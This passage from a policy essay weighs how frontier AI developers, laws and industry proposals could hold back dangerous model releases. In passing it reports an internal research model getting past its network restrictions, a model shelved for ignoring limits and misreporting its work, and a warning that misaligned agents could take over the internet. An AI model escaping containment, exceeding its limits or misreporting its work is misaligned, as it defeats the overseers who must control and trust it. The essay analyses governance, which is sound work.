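OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra fits the exception and shows that a developer can sometimes find serious faults before selling a model. The reports of much stronger unreleased models are harder to reconcile with the argument. If they are accurate, the public is seeing gradual improvements in models that lag behind the strongest ones, and it can't observe the models most likely to cause a new kind of accident.

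### Matching the pause to the risk

A hold on general release is well suited to some of these risks and almost irrelevant to others:

| Risk | Effect of a release hold | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Prevents it until release, but loses value once attackers have an equal model | Better classifiers and repaired software |
| The model causes damage while working for customers | Prevents it until release | More work on alignment before release |
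| The model causes damage inside the company or escapes from a test | None | Limits on internal use, or a pause in training if the danger arises there |
| Someone steals the weights | Very little | Better security before training begins |
| The model speeds up work on a more dangerous successor | Very little, and it may free chips for that work | A pause in training, or in using the model for research |
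| The public and governments fall behind | Makes it worse | Disclosure and access for independent researchers |

Most of the concerns in the Axios report are about control, so addressing them means limiting training and internal use. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model got past its network restrictions, according to unwire.hk. OpenAI now requires the environments in which it trains frontier models to be isolated from the internet. Delaying the model's release would not have prevented this breach, which happened while the model was still a research project.

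## Promises, laws and pressure that can hold a release back

Nothing in force in early December 2026 would require OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to hold back a flagship model for six months. Their safety frameworks set conditions for release rather than waiting periods, and a developer might take days or years to meet them. The laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish plans and report accidents. Any of these duties could still lead to a long delay, depending on who decides whether the developer has met it and what would allow the developer to release the model anyway.

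### What the safety frameworks require

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, so the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

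The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without any condition about rivals. Relying on that promise would have been a mistake, which is a reason to treat the current promises as statements of intent.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Of its four capability thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI, and one concerns the automation of research. At the lowest weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers and other protections at least as strong as they are now. None of the thresholds concerns hacking, so nothing in this version would have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos.

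Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models create similar risks anyway. If that argument is a major part of their reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. It defines such a model as one that could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or one that arrives when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it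 will delay until its own protections are as good.

The first promise is the closest any of these documents comes to a duty to wait six months. But it ends when the lead ends, and rivals have typically overtaken a record-setting model after about 15 weeks. The threshold may be close, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic's own test is stricter, because the pace must also be double the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much to the research.

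In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause "in any circumstances" it thought appropriate, including when the policy doesn't require it.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also control the risk during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. The board can overrule the decision.

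OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. The Decoder notes the condition that overall risk must not increase.

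The second developer to release a dangerous model can nearly always argue that it meets that condition, because a second model of the same kind may add little risk once the first is on the market. OpenAI's promise therefore depends on how cautious its least careful serious rival is.

Google DeepMind has a similar policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, if a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company needs a safety case before releasing it externally. A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

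| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Protections that vary by threshold, and a published analysis of any significantly more capable model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | An approved safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | An internal governance body |
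| What lets the company proceed anyway | Rivals with weaker protections, or the loss of its lead | A rival's release of a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Possibly, rivals that don't adopt similar measures |

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of how a safety threshold affects a flagship release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

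The Critical level didn't lead to a long hold because OpenAI's rule requires adequate safeguards but sets no minimum delay. OpenAI decided that restricting ordinary customers' access would meet the rule, so it sold Astra widely and kept the most powerful hacking abilities for trusted testers. The quick release doesn't prove carelessness, because OpenAI may have been building those safeguards long before August. But OpenAI judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, and it had a strong commercial reason to find the safeguards adequate.

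A developer can also partly block hacking without affecting the rest of a product. If a classifier blocks requests to attack a network, an accountant who uses the model will hardly notice. A filter can't easily remove a tendency to ignore limits or misreport work, because those faults appear in ordinary tasks. This may explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the company's highest danger level, but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, so a model can fail badly on honesty without crossing any threshold.

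The Critical level has stricter requirements than the High level for work inside the company, and it did affect that work. OpenAI slowed its development of Astra in August, but it is not known whether this changed the release date.

By October the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra had also reached the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI released it too. When a developer's second-best product crosses the highest threshold, a rule requiring months of delay each time would halt most of its business. The threshold now works more like a standing requirement for filters and vetted access.

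### Laws that could stop or delay a release

The European Union has the broadest powers of the governments considered here. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them and reduce their risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's sale in Europe, or to withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine developers that refuse.

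| Law | Operative words | What it could do to a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Lead to restriction, withdrawal or recall in Europe |
| California's SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | Make it costly to break the developer's own published rules |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents "within seventy-two hours" | Alert the state to a danger, but not block the model |

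The maximum European fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On annual revenue of $50 billion, the rate OpenAI gave investors in October, the fine would be $1.5 billion. The hypothetical 26-week delay in the cost estimate above lost $5.6 billion, so a developer that looked only at the money might prefer the fine. Choosing the fine would still be a poor gamble, because the Commission could keep pressing for withdrawal and other governments might do the same.

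All three leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to put a model on the market only if they find its risks acceptable. This obliges them to hold back a dangerous model, but the developer makes the first judgment about what is acceptable.

A regulator also needs to know that something has gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a duty to report serious incidents that depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

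#### Laws that enforce the developer's own rules

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promised in its framework to hold a model until outsiders had tested it, the state could fine it for releasing the model early. But the law doesn't require developers to include such a promise, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

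Developers can also write separate documents for the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi complains that the company has one submission for the law and a different one "for real". OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and says some of the company's internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A legal document has to use the law's definitions, so having two documents isn't necessarily evasive. But the promises most relevant to a release delay may be in the one the state can't enforce.

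New York came closer to requiring developers to hold back unsafe models. The legislature's original RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The amended law, which takes effect in January, is much closer to California's and requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

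So far the fastest way to stop a model has been export control, a power that Congress didn't create for AI safety. An export-control order in June cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5. A government could use such a power to block a flagship for six months, but that wouldn't count as a delay by the developer.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including the top three developers, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Amodei writes that it also recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

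The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it, and it doesn't set a waiting period. It may be most useful for a future delay as a forum. According to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman wrote that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing shared limits could advance those goals. An auditor could also make a delay easier to verify if the company let the auditor publish the findings.

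### Amodei's proposals and the 14-day trial

In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to require tests of leading models and said unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal can't block a model.

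In November, Amodei went further and called for regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. An expert agency would set capability thresholds that developers couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no values for them.

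His best-known proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next frontier models, except for safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one, with less and less human involvement. The developer could still sell the model to customers from the first day, so the waiting period wouldn't delay its release.

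Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay on itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own delay. Diario TI reports that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

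Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 six weeks after that. A 14-day wait is a fifth of the first gap and a third of the second. A 90-day wait is longer than either gap, so a model might be out of date before it could help with a successor. With either wait, the actual slowdown would be smaller than these comparisons suggest, because older models and human researchers would keep working in the meantime. Amodei's legal version would also cover only large jumps in capability.

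A company gives up little in a 14-day trial, so it might keep to one even under pressure, and Anthropic could learn how to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. But we could infer little from the trial about whether Anthropic would accept 90 days while its rivals accepted none.

### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published "Perplexity and Intelligence" on 22 November, eight days before Amodei's essay. He proposed limits that all developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). In September, he had already called for stronger safeguards and international coordination (Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, 2026).

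Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Raising *e* to the power of minus the score gives a typical probability for the correct token. The next table shows this probability for each score in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

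| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (an unnamed later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki expects more new abilities in the last range but doesn't know which ones, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to base a limit on a general measure, because a test for a particular danger helps only if somebody thought of that danger in advance. He also warned that AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

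The weaknesses are serious, and Pachocki lists several himself. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him conceding that developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different data. Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although reasoning and other post-training made the newer model far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

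OpenAI accepts that perplexity isn't enough on its own and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. Staff at METR were fairly positive. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and a colleague who preferred it to computing power as a measure because developers keep learning to do more with the same chips.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that passing the first limit should depend on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI complains that it paused training in September at "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times, citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the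 milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Amodei and Pachocki agree that developers shouldn't pass certain levels of capability until safety catches up. They differ mostly on who would enforce this. Amodei wants a law and an agency that can block a model, while Pachocki proposes a shared commitment among developers. Amodei's version is more likely to survive a disagreement, because a company that left a voluntary agreement could gain customers from those that stayed. Pachocki's could start sooner, and OpenAI has already published the figures it wants others to publish.

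Neither proposal would necessarily produce a six-month safety delay as defined here. Pachocki's limits would stop developers from building the model, so there would be no finished model to hold back. If a regulator blocked a release under Amodei's law, the developer wouldn't have chosen to wait. Either proposal could still keep a better model from customers for much longer than six months, and that might make the public safer.

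### Who writes the rules, and whether rivals can wait together

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies leading the AI race write its rules. He thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would make competitors adopt practices it already has. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Karpf expects that poorly paid embedded evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the companies they were meant to watch.

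Amodei does ask for binding law, and a regulator able to block Anthropic's models could hurt the company badly. Karpf's objection is more convincing about the details. A leading developer can afford audits that a smaller rival can't, although Amodei would exempt smaller companies. The leading developer can also propose thresholds that suit its own methods, and OpenAI likewise proposed a measure it has tracked for years. Legislators can take the companies' technical advice and still set the thresholds and choose the auditors themselves.

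Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to a joint delay. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to keep their next models off the market for six months, competitors would be agreeing to restrict supply, and American law prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Acting for safety reasons may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

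In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies can more easily defend a shared safety test than a shared release date, and Pachocki's limits fall somewhere in between. A law that imposed the wait, or explicitly allowed companies to agree on one, would largely solve the legal problem. Until such a law exists, the legally safest delay is one that a developer decides on alone, although that is also the kind that hurts the developer most.

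### Staff, investigators and courts

Employees can pressure a developer before a model comes out, when outsiders may not know it exists. Many Anthropic employees signed the 2026 letter calling for more coordination across the industry, which is easier for an executive to support than a demand that their company wait alone. Fears about unreleased models, like those Axios reported in November, could put more pressure on a developer if researchers acted on them by refusing to work on a launch or leaving for a rival.

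Anthropic's policy lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must see each complete risk report. Until July, the company promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with a few details removed. Secrecy about dangerous models is sensible, but it leaves fewer people able to object. Many employees of these companies also own shares, so a long delay could cost them money.

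Investigations usually begin after a release. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. Khan argues that the agency could already enforce the law much more aggressively against AI companies. An investigation can uncover test results and internal messages that a company would rather not publish, and executives who expect one may be more careful about overruling their safety staff. But investigating past conduct doesn't by itself stop the next release.

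Liability gives a developer a direct financial reason to wait. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the developer were liable for $300 billion in damage, a delay that cost $5.6 billion would pay for itself by reducing the chance of such a disaster by about 1.9 percentage points.

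But a company can't pay more than it has. If victims could recover at most $100 billion, the delay would have to reduce the chance by 5.6 percentage points to be worth the same money, even though the damage to everyone else would be the same. Victims would also have to show that the developer was at fault. If its rivals normally test a flagship for three months or less before release, a court might well decide that three months was reasonable care.
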